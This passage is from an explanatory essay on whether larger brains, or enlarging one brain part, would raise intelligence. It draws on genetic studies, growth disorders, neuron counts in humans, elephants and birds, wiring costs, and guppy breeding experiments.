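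The sibling result also rules out an explanation based on who marries whom. If intelligent people tended to choose partners with large heads, genetic variants that raise intelligence and variants that enlarge the brain would accumulate in the same families over generations, even if neither trait affected the other. But each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits a variant for a larger brain is no more likely than a brother or sister to inherit a separate variant for intelligence elsewhere in the genome. Marriage patterns could therefore create a correlation between families but not within them.

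Siblings still differ in illnesses and experiences, and using the brain might itself make it grow. Genetic variants help with these problems, as Lee and Morris (2025) explain in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also tend to raise intelligence. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by improving the connections between neurons.

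The results in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) fit this prediction. The study found 24 sites in the genome with strong links to brain volume. At all 24, the variant that went with a larger brain also went with a higher IQ. If the directions were random, the chance of this would be about one in 17 million. Of 243 sites with strong links to intelligence, only 151 (62%) had a variant that went with both higher intelligence and a larger brain.

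However, Lee and Morris note that the pattern weakens when larger studies add more sites. They suggest that volume may stand in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, enlarging a brain by swelling its cells or adding supporting tissue may not make it more intelligent, because neither adds neurons.

Some genetic evidence also suggests that intelligence affects brain size. In *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, genetic variants linked to cognitive ability predicted the volume inside the skull and the surface area of the cortex. This may be because thinking more makes the brain grow. But the variants could also enlarge the brain directly, since many of them must act on the brain first to affect ability. Overall, brain size, or something closely tied to it, probably has a modest effect on intelligence.

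Larger brains may also carry medical risks that an intelligence test alone would not detect. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, a genetic study of 79,174 people, found that variants for a larger skull volume were associated with a higher risk of Parkinson's disease, a lower risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and lower neuroticism. The variants may cause these differences, or they may accompany something else that does.

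### From one standard deviation to a doubled brain

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a person's brain volume is *z* standard deviations above the mean, the score to expect is

IQ = 100 + 15 × *r* × *z*

With *r* at 0.24, the predicted average IQ of people one standard deviation above the mean in brain volume (*z* = 1) is 103.6. Individuals with the same brain volume still differ widely. Someone in this group has about a 60% chance of scoring above 100, compared with 50% for someone with average brain volume.

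The same formula may not be reliable for much larger brains. In the sample studied by Cox and colleagues, the average brain volume was about 1,168 cm³ and the standard deviation was about 111 cm³. A brain twice the average size would be 10.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its predicted IQ under the formula would be 138.

Nobody has observed a healthy person with a brain close to that size. Cox and colleagues excluded values more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the largest brain they could have included was about 1,610 cm³, or 38% above average. Most participants were much closer to the average. Within that range, curves that differ widely for larger brains look almost the same. Suppose that each 9.5% increase in volume, rather than each extra 111 cm³, adds 3.6 points. At two standard deviations above the mean, this curve is only 0.3 points below the straight line,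 but for a doubled brain it predicts 127 instead of 138. If the benefit stopped at four standard deviations, the predicted score would never exceed about 114. Nave and colleagues found that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, at the extremes, although there are few people there to measure.

The formula can also fail for differences well inside the observed range. According to Cox and colleagues, men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. The formula would predict a gap of about five IQ points, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. Other features, such as women's thicker cortex, may compensate. So the effect of extra volume depends on what else differs, and an engineer can't use a correlation among existing people to predict what would happen after doubling one person's brain.

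Extrapolating from ordinary large brains to doubled ones is also difficult because ordinary large brains result from many small genetic and environmental influences, and selection has acted on most of the genetic ones for a long time. Any method that doubled a brain's size would have to work differently, and the closest natural examples are growth disorders.

### Brains that grow too much

Megalencephaly is an abnormally large brain. Doctors often set the cutoff at two standard deviations above the average for a person's age and sex, so some healthy people qualify. Large heads run in some families without any effect on intelligence. People with a very large brain are more likely to have a scan if they also have seizures or delayed speech, so studies from clinics exaggerate the harm.

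Mutations in the gene *PTEN* produce some of the largest human brains. The gene normally restrains a chain of signals that makes cells grow and divide. People with one faulty copy usually have a very large head and a raised risk of tumours. Some have ordinary intelligence, while others have autism or an intellectual disability. There is no sign that their extra brain tissue makes them more intelligent on average. But the carriers with ordinary intelligence show that a brain can grow well beyond the usual size and still work, which counts against the most pessimistic form of the tuning argument.

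It is hard to tell whether the size itself does harm in the other carriers. When researchers deleted *Pten* from some of the neurons of mice, the neurons swelled and grew too many branches, and the mice had seizures and behaved abnormally towards other mice. Rapamycin, a drug that dampens the same growth signals, reduced both the swelling and some of the abnormal behaviour. But rapamycin changed both the size of the cells and their chemistry, so we can't tell from this which one caused the problems.

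Hemimegalencephaly is closer to enlarging one part of the brain, because one half grows much larger than the other. It often causes severe epilepsy and intellectual disability. These problems could come from the kind of mismatch that Yudkowsky feared, but the enlarged half also has misshapen cells and disordered layers. Surgeons can often reduce the seizures by removing or disconnecting the enlarged half, which suggests that the abnormal tissue causes much of the harm.

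### Missing and extra stretches of DNA

People with missing or extra copies of a stretch of DNA allow a better comparison. Brain size increases with the number of copies of the region 1q21.1, as it does with the region involved in Williams syndrome. The pattern is reversed for another region, 16p11.2, where people missing a copy have larger brains than average and people with an extra copy have smaller ones. In both regions, too few or too many copies tend to lower cognitive scores. Despite their larger brains, people with a 16p11.2 deletion score roughly 25 IQ points below relatives without it.

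The 1q21.1 duplication enlarges the brain by only about 10%, which is close to one standard deviation of ordinary variation. Healthy people with brains that large score slightly above average on intelligence tests, but carriers of the duplication score below average. Size alone therefore can't explain their lower scores. Something about the proportions of their brains or the workings of their cells must also differ.

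The brain's proportions do differ, at least when the chromosome region is missing. In *Beyond the Global Brain Differences*, Boen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) compared the change in each region of a person's brain with the change in the whole brain. In 30 people with a 1q21.1 deletion, the surface area of the prefrontal cortex and the upper temporal lobe differed from normal by more than that of the cortex as a whole, and parts of the visual cortex differed by less. As with Williams syndrome, though, the scans can't separate the effects of altered proportions from those of faulty cells. For both copy-number changes and *PTEN*, the cellular fault is certain, but harm from mismatched sizes is only a possibility.

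### Autistic children with large brains

Some autistic children have brains that are unusually large for their body size. In a long-running project at the University of California, Davis, about 15% of autistic boys had such brains. Their IQs tended to rise less during early childhood than those of other autistic boys.

Among autistic people in general, brain volume predicts intelligence poorly. Pietschnig and colleagues list correlations from studies by Lefebvre, Williams, Yankowitz, Amaral and their colleagues, all of whom tested autistic people alongside controls. The number of people in each group is in brackets.

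| Study | Correlation in controls | Correlation in autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues | 0.23 (366) | 0.04 (328) |
| Williams and colleagues | 0.31 (352) | 0.08 (302) |
| Yankowitz and colleagues, first sample | 0.38 (216) | 0.05 (240) |
| Yankowitz and colleagues, second sample | 0.35 (89) | 0.25 (86) |
| Amaral and colleagues | 0.35 (49) | 0.01 (110) and −0.18 (19) |

The first two studies used overlapping data, so their results aren't independent. *Brain volumes, cognitive, and adaptive skills in school-age children with Down syndrome*, a 2024 study, found a clear negative relationship between brain size and general ability among the autistic children in its comparison group.

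A small group with overgrown brains could explain a correlation near zero. Suppose that 15% of a sample have brains two standard deviations larger than the rest and IQs one standard deviation lower. If the usual correlation of 0.24 holds within each group, the correlation across the whole sample is almost exactly zero. But this explanation does not fit the results of Amaral and colleagues well. Their 19 boys make up 15% of the autistic sample and are probably the ones with disproportionately large brains, yet the correlation was also absent in the other 110. Something besides overgrowth seems to weaken the link between brain size and test scores in autism. Perhaps the tests, which these boys took at about three years old, measure the abilities of young autistic children poorly.

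### Hydrocephalus and the missing brain

The opposite claim is that people can think normally with hardly any brain. In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the brain's inner cavities and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin reported in *Science* on patients of John Lorber, a British paediatrician. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who, according to Lorber, had "virtually no brain". Lorber also said that half of the patients whose skulls were 95% filled with fluid had IQs above 100.

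If this were true, brain size would hardly matter, and the correlations among healthy people would be hard to explain. But the evidence is very weak. Lorber seems never to have published the full data, and no record shows which IQ test the student took or when. Brain scanners of the 1970s could not reliably measure a layer of tissue a millimetre thick. The anthropologist John Hawks also pointed out that half of the general population has an IQ above 100. Many of Lorber's most severe cases were seriously disabled, so for half of the group to have an IQ above 100, the others would have to be more intelligent than ordinary people.

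The best-documented modern case is much less surprising. In 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a man with enormously enlarged brain cavities who had a job and a family. His IQ was 75, which is well below average. A journal retracted a later paper that presented scans as evidence of near-normal function, after it emerged that the images came from elsewhere.

A scan of compressed tissue also doesn't show how many neurons a person has lost. Pressure can squeeze the same cells into a smaller space, so a brain that seems to have lost most of its volume may have lost a much smaller share of its neurons. Surgery that removes or disconnects half the brain, usually to stop severe epilepsy, is a better test of actual loss. Children often keep or regain language afterwards, but they usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body. In one follow-up, only five of 24 adult patients had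 paid work. Epilepsy had often harmed the patients' development before the operation, so surgery did not cause all of these problems.

These patients show that a developing brain can adapt to extreme distortion, especially when it happens slowly or early in life. One man could still work and raise children with his brain tissue pushed against his skull, although human brains did not evolve to have that shape. This is evidence that brains are not very tightly tuned, at least in the position and shape of their parts. But it only shows that ordinary abilities can be preserved, and gives no reason to expect better ones.

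## Humans, elephants and crows

Brains differ far more between species than between healthy people. Among mammals they range from less than a gram in a shrew to more than 8 kg in a sperm whale, according to *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* (2012). By comparing species, we can learn how evolution enlarged brains and what animals gained and lost by it. This doesn't let us predict what would happen if someone doubled the size of a human brain all at once, because natural selection produced the differences between species in small steps, and in every generation the brain developed at its new size from the start.

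### How a part grows with the whole

Allometry is the regular way in which the size of one part changes as the size of the whole changes. Biologists usually describe it with a straight line on a graph of logarithms:

log (part size) = *a* + *b* × log (brain size)

If the slope *b* is 1, the part takes up the same share of the brain whatever the brain's size. If *b* is above 1, that share rises as brains get larger, and if *b* is below 1, it falls.

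Suppose the cortex has a slope of 1.1 and weighs 4 g in a 10 g brain, or 40% of the total. A 1,000 g brain is 100 times as large, so its cortex is 100^1.1, or about 158, times as large. It weighs 634 g and makes up 63% of the brain. A part with a slope of 0.8 that starts at 1 g, or 10%, grows to about 40 g and makes up only 4%. The cortex can't keep a slope of 1.1 indefinitely, because it would fill the entire brain once the brain weighed about 95 kg.

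*The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (Rodriguez and Granger, 2016) shows that the primate neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex, does have a slope above 1. This complicates Hanson's suggestion of enlarging every part by the same factor. In the example, uniform enlargement would give the 1,000 g brain a cortex of 400 g, more than a third smaller than the rule predicts. The difference hardly matters for modest enlargements. The rule predicts that a brain 20% larger would have a cortex about 22% larger.

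### One growth schedule or many separate changes

Biologists disagree about why the sizes of brain parts follow such regular patterns. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small mammals such as shrews). They could predict the sizes of brain parts very well from the size of the whole brain. The parts that grew most in large brains were those whose neurons form late in development, and neurons form in much the same order across a wide range of mammals.

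An example shows why late parts would grow most. Suppose the cells that produce neurons double in number every day, and that one brain part stops growing on day 10 and another on day 20. If the whole schedule becomes 10% longer, the early part gets one extra doubling and ends up twice as large, while the late part gets two and ends up four times as large. A single change in timing can therefore enlarge the whole brain and change its proportions.

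This is concerted evolution, in which brain parts grow or shrink together according to a shared allometric rule. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any behavioural ability would probably enlarge the whole brain except the parts that handle smell. *Developmental structure in brain evolution* (Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro, 2001) later found that for nine of 11 structures, an animal's body size and taxonomic group mattered less than how the structures varied together. On this view, the large human cortex could have begun as a by-product of a longer growth schedule, and human ancestors could have found uses for it afterwards.

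Barton and Harvey (2000), in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*, argued instead for mosaic evolution, in which one brain part changes size largely independently of the others. They found that the neocortex is about five times larger in primates than in insectivores, after adjusting for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that structures with strong anatomical and functional links evolved together, independently of changes elsewhere in the brain.

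Both camps relied on the same mammalian data, but they disagree partly about which comparisons matter most. Lee's *Evolution of mammalian brains* reports, from work by Damon Clark and colleagues, that brain proportions stay fairly constant within a single group of mammals despite huge differences in size. The proportions can differ between groups, as the neocortex's share does in primates.

Measurements of adult brains also can't settle why parts grow together. A shared growth schedule would link their sizes, but so would selection against animals whose parts no longer matched. In *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021) simulated both processes in populations of 100 individuals over 100 generations. They varied how far the parts shared one growth mechanism and how much each part depended on the others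 to be useful. Strong dependence kept the parts fairly similar in size even when they shared no growth mechanism. The simulation used no measurements of real brains, but it shows that concerted patterns alone are not evidence of a shared growth mechanism.

Genetic studies are more direct. If the same genes controlled the growth of every part, an animal that inherited one large part would usually inherit others. Montgomery, Mundy and Barton review studies in *Brain evolution and development* that found little or no genetic overlap between brain parts. They also describe many changes to single parts. Mice bred for running on wheels have a larger midbrain, and homing pigeons have a larger hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. In parrots and songbirds, neurons in the telencephalon, the front division of the brain, form later than in other birds, so the cells that produce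 them have more time to multiply. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that brain parts evolve together mostly because they work together, and that shared growth mechanisms play a smaller role.

Avin and colleagues point out a gap in this evidence. The genetic differences within a species may include many slightly harmful variants that selection will eventually remove, so they may not be the kind through which larger brains evolve. But studies of growth also give the strict concerted view only limited support. In *Testing hypotheses of developmental constraints on mammalian brain partition evolution, using marsupials*, Carlisle, Selwood and colleagues (2017) followed brain growth in three marsupial species, and their results did not support several of the strict view's predictions.

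Few biologists now defend either extreme. Supporters of concerted evolution accept that single parts sometimes change independently, and many think selection preserved the shared growth schedule because it was useful. *Optic tectum size correlates positively with eye size* (2025), a study of toads, describes growing evidence that regions can change independently. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (2026) reports support for both models in a salamander. Researchers have also bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, which *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025) describes as evidence for the mosaic view.

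### What this means for enlarging one part

The two explanations have nearly opposite implications for the tuning argument. If brain parts grow together only because they share a schedule, their proportions may be an accident of timing, and other proportions might work just as well. If they grow together because animals with mismatched parts did worse, the parts are tuned to one another. The mosaic theorists' explanation therefore supports the tuning argument best, even though they stress that single parts can change.

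Barton and Harvey found that linked brain structures evolved together. This suggests that an engineer who enlarged the frontal cortex might also have to enlarge the regions that exchange signals with it, but not the whole brain. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that someone could upgrade one part of the brain while adjusting the parts that depend on it.

The primate neocortex shows how far proportions can change in a working brain. In the toy formula, enlarging one part fivefold causes a net loss if *k*, the tightness of the tuning, is above about 0.62, which is lower than any value in the table of examples. Either the tuning is loose, or the right ratio changed as primates evolved different connections and ways of life. The second explanation seems likely, since tens of millions of years allow many small adjustments. So a brain with a much larger cortex for its size can work very well, but this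 doesn't mean that an otherwise unchanged brain could tolerate a sudden enlargement of the same size.

### Counting neurons

Two brains of equal volume can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counting the neuronal nuclei in small samples and scaling the count to the full volume.

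Primates fit neurons into larger brains unusually efficiently. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so doubling brain mass adds only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

*Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) gives the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons for a human brain, compared with about 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. But Goriely argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion for humans.

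By these counts, a human brain is an enlarged primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that it has about the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons, and a normal primate ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. People stand out for their total number of neurons. This supports Hanson's expectation that enlarging everything together can work, as long as the enlargement follows the scaling rules of primates. But the counts don't rule out that the wiring and chemistry of the human brain changed too, as Yudkowsky supposed.

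Deacon's enlarged frontal cortex is harder to reconcile with this account. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (2014) cites early measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. These figures suggest an unusual expansion in humans, because the prefrontal share not quite doubles between marmosets and chimpanzees, whose brains are roughly fifty times the size, but nearly doubles again between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are only about three times the size. Rodriguez and Granger disagree, and describe the front of the human cortex as exactly the size that allometry predicts.

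Neuron counts make the dispute less important. Montgomery and colleagues note that frontal regions take up a larger share of the cortex in larger brains, but not a larger share of its neurons, because frontal neurons become more widely spaced. Deacon's displacement hypothesis depends on the number of neurons, so a frontal cortex that is larger only because its cells are further apart would gain no extra influence.

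Elephants show that a brain's total neuron count can be misleading. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human number, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* (2021) reports that the elephant's cortex has twice the volume of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. Human cortical neurons are therefore nearly six times as densely packed.

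Evolution also added neurons to the elephant's cerebellum out of proportion to the rest of its brain. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (2018), while elephants have 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons may serve specialised senses and movements. If so, evolution greatly enlarged one part without wrecking the brain, but this probably improved a particular skill and not general intelligence.

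Crows and parrots have the opposite arrangement. Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, according to *Bird brains*, a commentary on their work. The birds also have a larger proportion of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex, for every one in the cerebellum. Flying animals need light heads, which may be why the birds' neurons became small and tightly packed.

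The bird pallium also groups many of its neurons in clusters, while the mammalian cortex arranges them in layers. *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) nevertheless describes similarities in how the circuits are organised. Birds and primates last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago, and some species of each became good at solving problems, so more than one arrangement can support intelligence. But evolution had a very long time to tune each arrangement in its own way, so the birds' success doesn't show that one could freely alter the human arrangement.

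### Do animals with more neurons think better?

Species with more neurons do seem to be more intelligent, to a considerable extent. The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed traits that might predict intelligence across species, which they judged roughly by the complexity of the animals' behaviour. Scientific American reports that they found a tight correlation only with the number of neurons in the cortex combined with how fast those neurons work. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) reports that bird species with more neurons in the pallium more often show new behaviours. It also reports that new behaviours went with both absolute brain size and brain size relative to the body, so it is hard to say which of these matters most.

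An older measure, the encephalization quotient, is the ratio of an animal's brain size to the average for a mammal of its body size. Schoenemann (2010), in *The Meaning of Brain Size*, shows why it can mislead. A cotton-top tamarin, a small monkey, has a quotient of about 1.8 and a chimpanzee about 1.7, but it would be surprising if the two were equally intelligent. The chimpanzee's brain is 167 g heavier than its body size predicts, while the tamarin's is only 4 g heavier.

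Absolute size often predicts behaviour nearly as well as relative measures do. Schoenemann cites a study of 32 primate species in which reports of animals learning from one another had a correlation of 0.58 with the absolute size of the neocortex and striatum (a deeper region that helps to select actions), and 0.69 with the size of these parts relative to the brainstem. Absolute size predicted performance better on one laboratory test, which measures how quickly an animal works out the general rule that one object in each pair always brings a reward, so that it learns each new pair faster than the last.

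All such comparisons have serious weaknesses. An animal may fail a test because it doesn't want the reward or because the test relies on a sense that is weak in its species. A visual puzzle with sweets as the prize would suit people better than dogs. Scientists also observe some species much more than others, and the data can't distinguish a behaviour that nobody has recorded from one that never happens. The neuron counts are uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants. If the lowest human estimate is right, some whales may have as many cortical neurons as people.

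Crows and ravens are hard to explain with any simple rule. Ravens match great apes in physical and social skills, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). A rook, which belongs to the same family, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain. A chimpanzee probably has over 5 billion in its cortex alone, assuming the cortex contains a fifth of its brain's neurons, as is typical of mammals. Either these tests miss much of what chimpanzees can do, or some birds get more ability from each neuron, perhaps partly because their neurons are closer together.

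AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of artificial intelligence, tried to compare birds and primates with the same number of neurons. Its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence across differing cortical architectures* (2019) used a primate and a parrot with about 3 billion neurons each, and another primate and parrot with about half as many.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons per gram |
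|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96 million |
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 182 million |

The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where they could, removed clues to whether each animal was a bird or a monkey. In the main survey, 77 online workers rated how intelligent the behaviour seemed. Overall, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates had a clear advantage.

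This result depends almost entirely on tool use. On a ten-point scale, the squirrel monkey beat the owl monkey by 3.7 points for tool use, and the macaw beat the grey parrot by 3.6. In the other categories, there was no statistically significant difference between the two monkeys or between the two parrots. The owl monkey and grey parrot scored badly because the researchers found no reports of them using tools in the wild, but grey parrots can use tools in captivity, and few people have studied them in the wild. The survey covered only four animals and its raters were not experts, so it is at most weak evidence that doubling the neuron count increases intelligence.

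### The costs of a larger brain

If extra neurons are useful, one reason most animals have so few is that they would have to find enough food to fuel them. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of the calories the apes burn, and the apes may spend up to eight hours a day finding enough to eat. According to Scientific American, Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking allowed human neurons to use a much larger share of calories about 1.5 million years ago, because people can get more calories from cooked food.

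Simulations also suggest that energy can limit brain size even when larger brains would be useful. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) evolved small artificial networks that searched for food and used energy for every node and connection. Networks that evolved only in changing surroundings stayed small. Those that first evolved in stable surroundings, where food was easier to get, ended up larger and later coped better with unpredictable change. The networks were very simple, but the result shows how selection can fail to reach a useful size because the early increases in size require too much energy.

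As Bostrom and Sandberg argued, plentiful food now makes a larger brain's energy needs much less of a problem, and Caesarean sections remove much of the risk at birth. The slow growth that comes with a larger brain is harder to avoid. Schoenemann reports that among non-human primates, the age of first menstruation has a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of brain weight. Even if a longer childhood is now tolerable, as Finney argued, parents would still have to care for their children for longer.

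Food and surgery can't remove the constraints of wiring. Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, estimates that the number of connections per neuron in mammals grows only as *N*^0.1, where *N* is the number of neurons in the cortex. The fraction of other neurons that each one reaches therefore falls as *N*^−0.9. Doubling the number of neurons adds about 7% to each one's connections but cuts the fraction it reaches by about 46%. To keep that fraction the same, each neuron would need twice as many connections, and the whole cortex four times as many.

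Larger brains partly avoid this problem by dividing the cortex into more areas, with most connections inside an area or between neighbouring ones. Karbowski calculates that the chance of a link between two areas hardly falls with brain size, even though the chance of a link between two neurons falls steeply. But these links still have to run through the white matter, the mass of long fibres that lies beneath the grey matter, where most of the cell bodies are. The formula for the ratio of white to grey matter is

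*V*w/*V*g ∝ *V*g^−0.1 × *K*³ × *Q*^1.5 / *τ*²

Here *V*w and *V*g are the volumes of white and grey matter, *K* is the number of cortical areas, *Q* is the chance that two areas have a link, and *τ* is the average delay between them. If the grey matter doubles and the number of areas rises by a fifth, while *Q* and *τ* stay the same, the ratio of white to grey matter rises by 61%, so the white matter must grow to about 3.2 times its former volume. A brain with slower signals or fewer links needs less white matter, but a brain can't have more areas, full connections, short delays and little white matter all at once.

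As real brains get larger, their white matter grows faster than their grey matter, but signals still take longer to cross them. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%, according to Scientific American.

Making the wires thinner runs into a different limit. Neurons produce signals by opening tiny channels in their outer membrane, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick fibre, but Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that it can set off a false signal in fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already near this width. Human brains may still not be as dense as they could be, since parrots and songbirds fit many more neurons into the same mass.

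A small enlargement causes only modest wiring problems. A brain with 20% more volume and the same shape is about 6% wider, so a signal at the same speed would take about 6% longer to cross it. Doubling the volume would add 26%. These problems are therefore unlikely to cancel the small advantage that people with larger brains have on intelligence tests, but they matter more as the brain gets larger. A brain twice as large might need a different layout, rather than the same parts enlarged in proportion.

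### Abilities that come from size alone

More tissue can make an animal better at what it already does, but human language looks like a new kind of ability. Rodriguez and Granger ask how a brain could gain such an ability simply by growing. They argue that only a few known kinds of computation can gain new abilities this way, and that the cortex may use one of them, the formal grammar. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building or recognising sequences, which need not be linguistic.

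For example, a simple machine might have to check whether a string contains some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. A machine with only a fixed number of internal states will lose count if the string is long enough. It can do the task if it also has a stack, a memory like a pile of plates in which it can reach only the top one. It adds a plate for each A and removes one for each B, and the numbers match if the pile runs out exactly when the string ends. The stack lets the machine handle a whole family of patterns that it could not handle before. Stacks nested inside other stacks allow more complex patterns, including those that linguists find in human sentences.

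Rodriguez and Granger suggest that the hippocampus works as a stack, because it replays sequences of activity forwards and backwards. The ratio of cortex to hippocampus rises in larger brains, and they propose that this allows more nesting. On this account, a primate brain that grew past a certain size would become capable of grammar without gaining any new part. With further growth, each extra level of nesting would add less than the one before. They think this may help explain why human ancestors' brains stopped growing and have shrunk slightly in the past 20,000 to 30,000 years.

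Parts of this conjecture are hard to test. Replay in the hippocampus is compatible with a stack, but it could serve other purposes. Rodriguez and Granger acknowledge that a large enough machine without a stack can imitate one with a stack up to any fixed depth, so it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a brain has one. They also rely on the claim that parts of the telencephalon very rarely depart from the allometric rule, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold difference in the neocortex between primates and insectivores. Artificial networks gain abilities as engineers train larger ones, so more kinds of computation may benefit from size than Rodriguez and Granger suppose.

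If they are right, even a human brain enlarged in perfect proportion would gain few new kinds of ability, though it could still work faster or handle some tasks more efficiently.

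## Guppies bred for larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a larger brain. Selective breeding comes closer because it can enlarge brains within a single species in a few generations. Researchers have bred mice for larger brains, but the experiments with guppies, which are small tropical fish, are more informative here because some of those experiments enlarged mainly one part of the brain.

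Biologists at Uppsala and Stockholm universities bred some guppies for the size of the whole brain and others for the size of the telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. Breeding for whole-brain size tests something close to Hanson's proposal to enlarge everything at once, while breeding for a larger telencephalon tests the change Yudkowsky warned against, enlarging one part of an otherwise ordinary brain.

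### The breeding design

*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* describes how researchers bred guppies for relative brain size. Because they couldn't weigh the brain of a living guppy, they let each pair produce at least two clutches of young, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and decided which young to breed from. They compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length, since otherwise they might have just bred bigger fish. Out of 75 pairs, they took young from the 15 with the largest relative brain size to start a large-brained line, and young from the 15 with the smallest to start a small-brained line. They selected again in later generations and never mated full siblings.

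The researchers did this with three separate stocks, producing three large-brained and three small-brained lines. They needed the repetition because a population of a few dozen fish also changes by chance. One large-brained line might be good at mazes for reasons unrelated to its brain, but this is unlikely to happen in all three independent lines.

Brains in the large-brained lines were 9% larger than those in the small-brained lines after two generations and about 15% larger after five. All three stocks responded quickly, which *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* interprets as a sign that the necessary genetic variants were already present. Breeding therefore mostly combined existing variants in new ways, and natural selection had probably already acted on many of those variants.

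*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) notes that brain regions did not differ in relative size between the lines, so the enlargement was roughly proportional. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* reports that, in females, the larger brains also had more neurons, packed about as densely as in small brains. By the fifth generation, the difference in neuron number was 11.9%. The extra tissue was therefore not just swollen or supporting cells, which the genetic studies of human brain size suggested might do little for intelligence.

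### What the larger brains did, and what they cost

Kotrschal and colleagues first tested whether females could learn to tell two numbers apart. They put a card with two symbols at one side of the tank and a card with four at the other, and always placed food by the same number. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which one each fish swam to first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often.

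Males are hard to motivate with food, so in another experiment the reward for solving a maze was access to females. Large-brained males learned the route faster. In a 2015 study by Kotrschal and others, brain size also affected survival under threat from a predator, but only in females.

The guppies with larger brains also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size* (Fong, Rogell and colleagues, 2021) lists two further harms that later studies found: a weaker innate immune response, the body's first defence against infection, and a shorter natural lifespan. None of these harms impairs thinking. They are the kind that Algernon's Law predicts, and they may explain why wild guppies have not evolved larger brains.

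Bostrom and Sandberg argue that plentiful food removes much of the disadvantage of a larger brain. The guppy results complicate that argument, because the large-brained fish had fewer young and died sooner even with regular meals and no predators in their tanks. A larger brain wouldn't necessarily harm people in the same ways, since humans and guppies divide their energy very differently. But the results are a reason to measure health and lifespan, as well as test scores, in any attempt to enlarge a brain.

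### Healy and Rowe's doubts

Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the number test showed better learning in the large-brained females. A fish can learn which card goes with food only if it has visited both cards, and perhaps the small-brained fish fed too little during training. Large brains need more energy, so the large-brained females might have been hungrier and practised more. They might also have had an unlearned preference for one number of symbols, or noticed visual cues more easily.

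Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish must have fed each day, because it received food only in the sessions. In a separate check on 24 females, the large-brained fish ate an unfamiliar food no more readily than the others. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference for either number. The optic tectum, which processes vision in fish, was not relatively larger in the large-brained fish, although it should have been if they relied more on sight.

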